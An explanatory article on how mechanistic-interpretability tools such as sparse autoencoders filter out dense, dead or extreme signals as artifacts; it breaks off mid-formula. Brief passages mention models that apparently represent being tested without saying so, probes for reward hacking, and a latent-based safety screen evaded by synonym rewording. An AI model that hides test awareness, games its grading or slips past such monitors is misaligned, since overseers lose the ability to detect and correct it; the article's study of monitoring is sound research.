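# How interpretability methods decide which signals to discard as artifacts

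## How interpretability tools read a network, and where they filter

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A large language model computes too many activations to inspect by hand, so researchers build tools that search them for patterns and describe each one. The tools leave some things out, partly on purpose. Researchers have discarded patterns that occur too often or never, values far larger than their neighbors, and whole positions in a text. They usually judged these to be artifacts, which are patterns that someone mistakes for a fact about the network's computation. Some of those judgments held up, but in other cases the network turned out to depend on the discarded signal.

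### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, the vector has 768 entries. Some tokens, called special tokens, represent no text and mark structure, such as the start of a sequence or the end of a chat turn.

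The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write one layer as two additions:

H′ = H + Attention(H)

H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)

Here H holds the current vectors of all the tokens. The attention step moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a block of simple units called neurons) then transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the token's existing vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and because it is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of separate components. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, traces several common techniques back to this property.

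An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head scores that token and every token before it, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. If the head gives a verb's subject a weight of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other tokens, its output for the verb is mostly information about the subject. Because the weights always add up to one, the head has to put them somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant.

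The network also rescales the residual stream before each of the two steps, which is called normalization. RMSNorm, the version in Google's Gemma models, divides every entry of a vector by the root mean square of all the entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) therefore come out the same, because they point in the same direction and differ only in length. Normalization also makes each output entry depend on all the input entries. If one entry in a vector of 768 ones is raised to 1,000, the root mean square goes from 1 to about 36, and dividing by it shrinks every other entry from 1 to about 0.03.

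Interpretability researchers often leave this step out of their equations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field for AI safety, openly omits it as an approximation, which lets it treat the residual stream as a plain sum. This approximation hides how one extreme value affects the values around it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look instead for meaningful directions in the space of activations. The best-known tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design, trained on Google's Gemma 3 models.

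The encoder comes first. It takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each entry of a large dictionary:

f = σ(Ex + b)

Each row of the matrix E is a pattern to match against x, b is a list of offsets, and the function σ sets every number below a threshold to zero. Researchers call the dictionary entries latents, and a latent fires, or is active, when its number is above zero. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have between about 16,000 and one million latents, many more than the activation vector has entries.

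The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's number, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector c. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The term on the left is the squared error between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The term on the right counts how many latents fire and charges λ for each. L0 is that count averaged over many tokens, so an L0 of 50 means that on average 50 latents fire on a token. A higher λ gives a lower L0 and a worse reconstruction. (For the released SAEs McDougall and colleagues replaced the plain count with a penalty that pulls L0 toward a chosen target, from 10 to 150. Older SAEs penalized the sum of the latents' values, which also shrinks the values themselves,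 and TopK SAEs simply keep the K largest and set the rest to zero.)

The penalty makes the SAE drop weak signals. Suppose an activation contains an amount c of a direction that has length one and is perpendicular to all the others in use. Leaving that direction's latent off adds c² to the squared error, and switching it on adds λ, so the loss is lower with the latent off whenever c² is smaller than λ. If λ is 0.25, a component of size 0.4 stays off, because 0.16 is less than 0.25, while a component of size 2 comes on. This comparison doesn't include what the network later does with the component, so a faint signal is dropped even if it decides the model's answer. McDougall and colleagues tried to correct for this in a few of their SAEs by adding a short round of training whose loss also includes how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions.

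To label a latent, researchers usually give a language model some texts on which the latent fires and some on which it does not, and ask for a description. They then give a model that description with a fresh mix of texts and ask which ones make the latent fire. The share of right answers is an automated interpretability score. A good score means that the description fits the latent, but it does not show that the latent matches anything in the network. This is why researchers distinguish a latent from a feature, which is a property that the network itself represents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls features hypotheses about variables that the model uses.

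Ladner and Althoff make the same point about the whole method, arguing that its labels describe a stand-in for the network. In their example, a safety auditor reads latents to screen requests. On a sentence about cultivating a pathogen, the strongest latents concern pathogens. When synonyms replace some of the words, the strongest latents concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through. Ladner and Althoff concede that the network itself may react differently to the new wording, but the auditor cannot tell from the latents alone whether it does.

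### Transcoders, probes and ablation

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore approximates a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations at one point in the network. Researchers use transcoders to trace how latents at one layer activate latents at a later layer.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to tell texts that have some property from texts that don't. If it succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it. Probes need no dictionary, and they tend to do at least as well as SAEs for properties that researchers can name in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether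 a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers on SAE latents did not beat classifiers on the raw activations. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the SAE has already lost some of the information. They argue that SAEs are useful instead for finding concepts that nobody thought to specify.

If that is right, filtering does the most harm when people use SAEs to find unknown concepts, which is where SAEs are most useful. They can't check whether the SAE lost a concept by probing the raw activations for it, as they could if they already knew what to look for.

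Ablation tests whether a component matters. The researcher sets it to zero, or to its average value, and watches what happens to the output. With an SAE this takes some care. Replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction changes two things at once, because the reconstruction error (whatever the SAE failed to rebuild) disappears along with the latent under study. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend adding only the difference to the original activation:

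x′ = x + D(f′ − f)

where f′ is the edited list of latents. This leaves the error in place. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that an ablation without effect proves little, because a network may have a second route to the same result. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, met this when they switched off neurons in language models. It usually took changes to many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

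### What laboratories use the tools for in 2026

For years the aim was to reverse-engineer networks completely, but the large laboratories have changed their priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic toward work that should help safety immediately or within about 18 months. Anthropic's team now wants to catch misaligned behavior that a model's written reasoning does not reveal, and to find the causes of unwanted behavior after it occurs. One motive is that written reasoning may become less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems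 without writing out the steps.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The audit used a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into a text description and another that turns the description back into an activation. The descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so in its output. OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier method for studying a model that had become misaligned through further training. The method first selects the SAE latents whose activity differs most before and after that training. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability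 company Goodfire, describes probes that detect when a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. When such tools are used for monitoring, wrongly discarding a signal as an artifact can do more harm than making a scientific description inaccurate, because the monitor can miss the behavior it is meant to detect.

### Where a signal can drop out

The choice of data, the training objective, the evaluation and the display of results can each keep a signal in the network out of the published findings.

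The choice of data can also filter out signals, as it does in a recent version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens, which lists the concepts that a model is about to put into words. It averages, over many token positions, how small changes in an activation affect what comes later in the network. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain that some positions contribute so much noise that they spoil the average. They sorted the activations into clusters, made a separate estimate for each cluster, and combined the estimates with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The new lens brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, which is a good reason to leave those clusters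 out of it. But this is not evidence that the network does not use the activations in those clusters, because the weights depend on how good the readouts are and not on what the network does with the activations.

The training objective can also filter signals through penalties other than the usual sparsity penalty. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on latents that fire on a large share of tokens, and with an aggressive setting they eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The information those latents would have carried must then go into other latents or into the reconstruction error.

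McDougall and colleagues measured how well the SAEs rebuild activations on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and masked the special tokens before averaging. An SAE can therefore fail badly on the first token of every sequence without lowering its score. They masked the same tokens when they measured how often each latent fires.

The last filtering step comes when results are displayed. An attribution graph shows which latents fire on one prompt and how they affect each other. The full graph is too large to read, so the standard procedure keeps only the latents that matter most for one predicted token.

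Some of these omissions are harder to undo than others. A researcher can prune a graph less or rerun a masked evaluation without the mask. But if the training penalty prevented a latent from forming, the researcher has to train a new SAE to find out what it would have represented. Finding out what the tool would have learned from data that never reached it also requires new training.

### What people mean by "artifact"

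Researchers use the word "artifact" for at least four different things, and people often assume that an argument for one of them settles the others.

A *tool artifact* exists in the output of the measuring instrument and not in the network. The sparsity penalty can produce one. Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" separately, and the two often occur together. On a red triangle, the loss adds the penalty λ twice for an SAE with one latent for each concept, but only once for an SAE with a single "red triangle" latent. Training can therefore favor a combination that the network does not use. Earlier experiments found such combinations in toy models, and McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem whether SAEs on real language models learn them too. A tool artifact should disappear with a better tool, and a researcher who has correctly identified one can discard it without losing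 information about the network.

An *architectural by-product* is something the network really does compute, but because of how its designers built it rather than because the task requires it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, gives an example from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network used in much early interpretability research. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which weak tools then made look worse. In a version with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and it shows how architectural by-products and artifacts of the tools can mix in a single observation. The two still need different treatment, because changing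 tools would not remove a by-product, and later layers may have come to depend on it, so a description of the network that omits it can be wrong.

An *irrelevant signal* is also real, and the network may well need it, but it has no bearing on the question being asked. For example, in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, one project removes information about which language a text is in from a model's representations, so that a search engine can match a French question with an English answer. Another strengthens the same kind of information to control which language a chatbot writes in. Calling a signal irrelevant therefore makes sense only for a stated purpose. The label doesn't carry over when the purpose changes, so a filter built for a study of grammar may be quite wrong for a safety monitor.

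*Random variation* is what changes between runs when the thing under study stays the same. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values can end up with different dictionaries, and McDougall and colleagues released some of their SAEs in several such versions. A latent that appears in only one version may be an accident of training, or it may be a real feature that the other dictionaries, which have limited room, left out. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent can also recur in every run and still be mislabeled. If the sparsity penalty favors a "red triangle" latent in one run, it will probably do so in every run.

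## Features that fire on too many tokens

An SAE is meant to describe each token with a few latents, each responding to something specific and therefore rare. Most latents in a trained dictionary do fire rarely, but a few, called dense latents, fire on 10 to 50% of all tokens. Chen and Batson (2025), in *Interpretable dense features*, admit that their team at Anthropic often assumed this activity was uninterpretable noise. Google DeepMind's team changed its training method to prevent dense latents from forming. Since 2025 there has been good evidence that some dense latents track things the network uses, such as a word's position in its sentence or the uncertainty of the next prediction, but more than half are still unexplained.

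### Why dense latents looked like noise

The main evidence against dense latents was that they were hard to interpret. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, and compared it with TopK SAEs and the earlier Gated SAE on Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret.

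Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that changing the loss could remove dense latents. They added in a footnote that this might make reconstruction less accurate, because Gated SAEs could already be close to the best reconstruction possible without dense latents. If that is right, dense latents were at least helping the SAE reconstruct the activations.

In dictionaries of 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06%, or about 80, fired on more than 10% of tokens. But these latents appear in an SAE's output much more often than this share suggests. In these SAEs, fewer than 100 latents in total fired on a token. If 70 latents each fire on 20% of tokens, they account for an average of 14 of the latents active on each token.

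### What the L0 penalty charges for

The usual sparsity penalty doesn't prevent dense latents from forming. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so a latent that fires on 2% of tokens adds 0.02 and one that fires on half of them adds 0.5. For a dictionary of a given size, a penalty on L0 therefore controls the average frequency but not how widely the frequencies vary.

In a dictionary of 1,000 latents with an L0 of 20, every latent could fire on 2% of tokens. Alternatively, 20 latents could fire on 50% of tokens each, contributing 10 to L0, while the other 980 contribute the remaining 10 by firing on about 1.02% each. The sparsity penalty is the same for both, so training will settle on the uneven dictionary whenever it gives a lower reconstruction error. TopK SAEs also allow this unevenness, because K fixes how many latents fire on a token but not which ones.

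Averages of interpretability scores can hide the difference too. In a March 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the usual average weights every latent equally. If the 980 rare latents in the uneven dictionary score 0.8 and the 20 dense ones score 0.1, the plain average is 0.79, which looks excellent. But the dense latents account for half of all latent activity, so an average weighted by firing frequency is only 0.45.

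Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case of an SAE in which almost every latent responds to one particular pair of adjacent tokens, while the few remaining latents reconstruct the whole activation. Its unweighted average interpretability score would be very good even though the interpretable latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted score alongside the unweighted one.

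### DeepMind's penalty on frequency

The post is better known for its finding that simple probes detect harmful requests more reliably than SAEs do. It also describes an attempt to train dense latents away, with a penalty that rises faster than the firing frequency:

Σ p(1 + p/p₀)

The sum runs over all latents, p is each latent's firing frequency, and p₀ is the frequency at which the extra penalty equals the ordinary one. With p₀ at 0.1, the total penalty for the even dictionary from the example is 1,000 × 0.02 × 1.2 = 24. In the uneven dictionary, the 20 dense latents add 20 × 0.5 × 6 = 60 and the other 980 add about 11, for a total of about 71.

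The linear part of the formula keeps the dictionary from losing its rarest latents along with its densest. A penalty on p² alone would be almost flat near zero, so a rare latent could fire more often with hardly any increase in the penalty. Training would then raise the lowest frequencies as well as reduce the highest.

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution much the same. Reconstruction was slightly worse at a given L0 but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Unweighted averages of interpretability showed no clear pattern. On the weighted average, the new SAEs tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, and above a certain L0 their scores rose with L0, while those of nearly all the other SAEs fell. Smith and colleagues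 have no good explanation for this.

They did not claim the penalty was an improvement. They had not tested the SAEs on practical tasks such as steering a model, and they were unsure whether to remove dense latents at all, since these might be meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted. They also suspected that the penalty might just split each dense latent into several rarer ones that were equally hard to interpret, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug".

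A commenter on the post raised the same concern. Dense latents might be the axes of a space that the network uses all the time, in which case breaking them up would make the dictionary less faithful to the network even as its scores improved. The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc, because the standard sparsity loss is justified by its relation to how briefly the activations can be described, and there is no comparable reason why the spread of the frequencies should matter.

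One of the team replied that something like this was quite plausibly happening, and that they had published the idea for others to build on. The team member also argued that ad hoc training methods often work well in machine learning as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter accepted this but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure that. The doubt seems justified here. A narrow fragment of a broad signal can be easier to describe than the whole, so the score can go up without the dictionary becoming more accurate.

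### Retraining an SAE without the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed everything along the directions of its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents.

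As a control, they deleted the directions of the same number of ordinary latents, and the SAE trained on those activations still had many dense latents. The pattern was the same for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 latents. The number of dense latents leveled off within roughly the first 100,000 training steps, and longer training did not reduce it.

If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had some too, so this is strong evidence that dense latents come from the activations. But Sun and colleagues ran the experiment on only one layer of one model. Their control matched the number of deleted latents but not the variance removed with them, and dense directions probably hold much more of it. The experiment also can't show whether the network uses the signal.

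An earlier workshop paper led by Sun, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs differing only in their random starting values learn different dense latents, but that each SAE's dense latents together span the same subspace. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report something similar for unstable latents in general in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

A dense latent may be hard to label even when it lies in an interpretable subspace, which weakens the case for discarding it because of a low interpretability score. A latent that fires on most sentences incurs the sparsity penalty almost all the time, so there is little pressure on it to align with one meaningful direction rather than a mixture of two. Sun and colleagues saw signs of such mixing between latents that track sentences and latents that track paragraphs.

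### Why they come in opposite pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points almost exactly the other way. Stolfo et al. (2025), in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, described this in another workshop paper, and the two groups then joined forces. To measure it, Sun and colleagues give each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

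Here, e is a latent's row in the encoder, d is its column in the decoder, and cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. If both cosines are −0.97, the score is 0.94. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The link between density and pairing held in GPT-2 as well as Gemma 2 2B, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

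The two latents in a pair never fire together, according to the workshop paper led by Sun. They behave like two halves of a single line, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically why an SAE would split a line this way. Suppose a signal takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. If the SAE's constant vector c sets the baseline at 0, one latent can carry the signal, but it has to fire on 80% of tokens and its average value is 2. If c sets the baseline at 2, one latent covers the values 3 and 4, and a second, pointing the other way, covers 0 and 1. Each then fires on 40% of tokens, and their average values add up to only 1.2. A training penalty on the size of the latents' values therefore favors the pair.

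The best baseline is the median of the signal. When a signal sits at its lowest value on more than half of all tokens, the median is that lowest value and one latent is enough. Otherwise the median falls inside the range and the SAE needs exactly two latents, however unevenly the values cluster. Each of the two then fires on at most about half of the tokens, which fits the observation that dense latents rarely fire on more than 50% of tokens. The match is approximate because Dorrell's proof assumes a penalty on the latents' values, whereas Sun and colleagues studied JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

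The pairing also depends on the rule that latents can't be negative. Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative values. In a toy model described in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one latent that could be positive or negative replaced two opposite ones. So the SAE causes the split, and in that narrow sense a pair is an artifact of the tool, but the line that the two latents share is still in the network's activations.

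### What the dense directions represent

Sun and colleagues then looked for meaning in the dense latents of Gemma Scope, an earlier set of SAEs for Gemma 2. They searched every layer of Gemma 2 2B and found six classes of these latents, each with its own automatic test.

| Class | What the latents track | How a latent qualifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last period, the last newline or the start |
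| Context-binding | a topic that differs from one text to the next | steering changes the topic in the intended direction more than 75% of the time |
| Null-space | parts of the residual stream with little direct effect on the next token | more than 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in ten directions that the output barely responds to |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
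| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | the part of speech predicts firing with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal-component | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

Some dense latents have an obvious reason to fire on so many tokens. A model needs to track its position in a sentence to predict periods well, and every token has a position. The latents that track paragraphs also seem to respond to real structure and not just to formatting, because extra newlines in the middle of a paragraph did not disrupt them.

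The mix of dense latents changes with depth. Latents for sentence and paragraph position appear mostly before layer 10, and those for meaningful words also appear early. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers. Alphabet latents are dense only in the last layer, where 21 of them make up 20% of all dense latents.

These tests are mostly correlational, so a latent that correlates with sentence position could be tracking something else that changes over the course of a sentence. For two of the classes, though, Sun and colleagues intervened on the network to test what effect the directions have.

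### A signal with almost no direct effect on the output

At the end of a language model, a matrix turns the last activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some directions of this vector strongly affect the scores, while others have almost no effect. Researchers call the weakest directions the matrix's null space, or more exactly its quasi-null space, because their effect is not quite zero. Earlier work found that this subspace still holds a substantial part of the residual stream's length.

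Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder weight falls in the ten weakest directions. In the last layer, 99.6% of latents had less than 0.2 of their weight there. Of the remaining 0.4%, 75% were dense, and they made up 40% of all dense latents in the SAE. These dense latents are hard to interpret in the usual way because the texts on which they fire show no clear theme, and the tokens they promote are mostly odd ones that rarely appeared in the model's training data.

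Features that write to the null space of the unembedding matrix can still affect the output through normalization, because a larger null-space component shrinks everything else in the vector, including the parts that determine the token scores. Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model gives the first token a probability of 88%. If the null-space component grows until the vector's root mean square doubles, the scores fall to 2 and 1, and the first token's probability falls to 73%, though the ranking stays the same.

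To test this, Sun and colleagues replaced the residual stream's component along each latent's direction with a constant and measured the change in the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher the more evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Some null-space latents, most notably latent 14325, changed the entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did. The activity of latent 14325 and its opposite partner also closely followed the entropy on ordinary text.

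They then repeated the ablation while holding the normalization factor at its original value. The effect shrank substantially, so most of it runs through normalization. If the direction affected the scores directly, freezing the factor should have made little difference. This result is the best evidence that the network computes with a dense direction, although the direction would seem to do almost nothing in equations that leave out normalization.

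Sun and colleagues found, however, that removing some null-space latents had a negligible effect on entropy. They speculate that these latents may carry another signal, perhaps one connected with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Context-binding latents fire on long unbroken stretches of text, and within an opposite pair the active latent often switches when the topic does. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, a slot that holds whichever topic is current.

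Sun and colleagues tested the idea by steering Gemma 2 2B. They gave it a text of at least 400 tokens and noted which phrases had activated each latent of a pair. They then had the model continue the text three times, once without steering and once steered toward each latent. A second language model classified each continuation as closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear. Among the cases in which steering changed the classification, they measured how often it changed in the intended direction. For one pair in layer 13, it did so 81.5% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random changes.

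The judge then compared the same kind of continuation with phrases that had activated the latents in other texts. It labeled 53 to 80% of these cases unclear, compared with 2 to 5% for the best pairs when the phrases came from the same text.

Part of that gap is unsurprising, because any continuation resembles the text it continues more than an unrelated one. But this can't explain why steering moves the topic in the right direction. The experiment does not rule out a harder objection that Sun and colleagues raise themselves, which is that the latent may have one fixed meaning too abstract for a language model to put into words.

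If these latents do act as registers, they will always do badly on automated interpretability tests, because no single description of a register fits every text. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to explain one of these latents using examples from a single text, the model gave specific answers, such as a particular series of books. It gave vague phrases about lists of related items when the examples came from several texts.

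The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy blends of sparse features and do not represent anything dense. The title of their paper is therefore broader than their results, which show that some dense latents are features but do not establish whether the rest are.

### Dense latents in a transcoder

Chen and Batson studied a different tool on a larger model, a cross-layer transcoder that their team had trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its 30 million latents each read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. They tried to interpret the ten most frequently firing latents by hand and found interpretations that seemed plausible to them for six, mostly involving grammar and punctuation. One responds to content words, another to newlines and another to commas. One fires where a sentence is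 unlikely to end, and another where a sentence or clause could end.

Chen and Batson were surprised that any dense latents remained in a dictionary of 30 million, since larger dictionaries tend to split broad latents into narrower ones. They take this as a hint that all ten have some interpretable role. It is only a hint, because they did not report any interventions on these latents, and people can often find a plausible interpretation of a pattern after the fact.

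They found no opposite pairs. The two latents with the most nearly opposite meanings, those for unlikely and possible sentence endings, had a cosine similarity of −0.14. Chen and Batson see no reason to expect pairs here. An SAE needs two latents to rebuild both ends of a line, whereas a transcoder's latents describe steps of computation, and not every step needs a reverse. This supports Dorrell's account because it suggests that the pairs come from the SAE's task.

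### What a frequency penalty does to the signal

DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, used a penalty that could remove every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues confirmed this by measuring firing frequencies on 50,000 sequences. They also found that latents that fire more often are slightly less interpretable on automated tests. They did not trace what happened to the information that dense latents would have carried.

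The penalty changes only the SAE, so the signal is still in the network. The SAE's constant vector c can absorb the average of the signal, but the variation around the average has to go into rarer latents or into the error. (The transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 have another outlet, because many of them include a direct linear path from input to output that involves no latents.)

The formula itself strongly favors splitting a signal across latents. Suppose a signal is present on 80% of tokens and only one latent has to fire for it at a time. An ordinary L0 penalty is 0.8 whether one latent carries the signal or 80 latents share it. Under the DeepMind formula with p₀ at 0.1, the penalty is 7.2 for one latent, 4 for an opposite pair that fires on 40% of tokens each, 1.6 for eight latents at 10% each, and 0.88 for 80 latents at 1% each. Splitting therefore reduces the penalty if the signal can be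 divided into parts that occur at different times. Position in a sentence divides easily into early, middle and late, but it is less clear how an SAE would divide the entropy signal.

The measurements by Smith and colleagues fit this explanation, since reconstruction got only slightly worse when dense latents disappeared. It should have worsened more if their signal made up much of the variance and had all gone into the error. The frequency distribution kept its shape, but this is weak evidence either way. If 70 latents that each fire on 20% of tokens split into latents that fire on 1%, they would add about 1,400 latents, or 1% of the dictionary, which is too few to notice in a histogram.

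But an SAE can reconstruct activations well overall and still lose a weak signal. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give an extreme example from Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. A few values in the model's activations are enormous, so almost all the variance lies along one direction. SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Such an SAE could lose a dense signal of modest size without visibly lowering the total variance explained.

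Delisle and Tan also measured Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share of variance was about 2.1 times as large outside the strongest direction as overall. This is possible only if the SAEs reconstruct the strongest direction better than the rest, so that direction, at least, did not end up in the error. It may not be typical, because extreme values at a few tokens could account for much of its variance, and capturing those values would not require a dense latent.

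Their work also gives a reason to worry about splitting. Without a frequency penalty, TopK SAEs often reconstruct the strongest direction from dozens of latents that each point only partly along it and whose other components cancel out. The set of latents differs between training runs. Removing one of them can badly harm the model's predictions, mostly because the other components no longer cancel, so the latent looks important although it represents nothing in particular. In Gemma 2 2B, however, two latents lie close to the strongest direction and reappear in every run. They are probably the opposite pair that Sun and colleagues found there. If a frequency penalty split such a pair into fragments, the dictionary would be harder to interpret and more likely to mislead.

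Researchers could test directly where the information goes by training two SAEs on the same activations, one with the penalty and one without. They could then train probes to predict sentence position or output entropy from each SAE's reconstruction and from its error. If the penalty moves the information into the error, the probe on the error should do better with the penalty than without it. If the penalty moves the information into other latents, the reconstruction should still contain it, and the number of latents needed to recover it would show how far it had split. Neither Smith and colleagues nor McDougall and colleagues report such a test.

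### Dense latents and safety

No published study seems to have tied a dense latent to deception, harmful intent or a model's awareness that it is being tested, and none of the six classes concerns these. The entropy direction comes closest, because a model's confidence matters when people decide whether to trust its answers, but Sun and colleagues did not examine whether it helps detect mistakes. If context-binding latents are registers, a monitor that gives each latent one fixed label would misread them in most texts.

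The lack of a known case is weak reassurance because many dense latents remain unexplained and density depends on the data. Dorrell describes a latent that responds to French loan words, from an SAE for GPT-2 trained on mostly English web pages. It fires rarely on those pages but widely on French Wikipedia. Similarly, a latent for "this looks like a test" could be very rare on web pages and dense in a collection of test transcripts.

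This matters for SAEs trained on conversations, as some in Gemma Scope 2 are. Some properties, such as the role the model is playing or the user's hostility, hold for an entire conversation. If a model represents such a property on every token, and more than a tenth of the training text comes from conversations that have it, a single latent for it would exceed the 10% limit and be penalized. Nobody has shown that this happens. Sun and colleagues tested on general text, not conversations with an assistant, so their results were unlikely to include such signals.

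## Features and neurons that never fire

Researchers call a latent or neuron dead if it never fires on the data they check. Dead latents can be deleted without changing the network, because they are part of the SAE, or the SAE's reconstruction of that data. Neurons are part of the network, so deleting a dead one could remove behavior that the data didn't trigger. In SAEs for language models, most dead latents seem to be unused capacity in the dictionary. But never firing on a sample only shows that a latent or neuron rarely fires on similar data, which matters if someone has deliberately hidden a behavior in the network.

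### How a latent dies

A latent learns only from the tokens on which it fires. Training changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. If a latent's pre-activation is well below zero, a small change in its encoder weights leaves its output at zero, so training doesn't change those weights. A latent that never fires on any token therefore can't recover by itself.

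Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of one design on many kinds of network. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Simon and colleagues traced much of the difference to the moment before training starts. At that point, a latent's number for an activation x is the product of its random encoder row w with x, which splits into two parts:

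w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, so w·μ is the same for every token and only the remainder depends on the token. Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate adds −10 to the latent's pre-activation, and the other coordinates almost never add enough to cancel that, so the latent is dead from the start of training. With a weight of +0.01, it would fire on almost every token, so the same offset can produce both dead and dense latents.

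Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, their formula for the share of latents that never rise above zero is

Φ(−4.26/γ)

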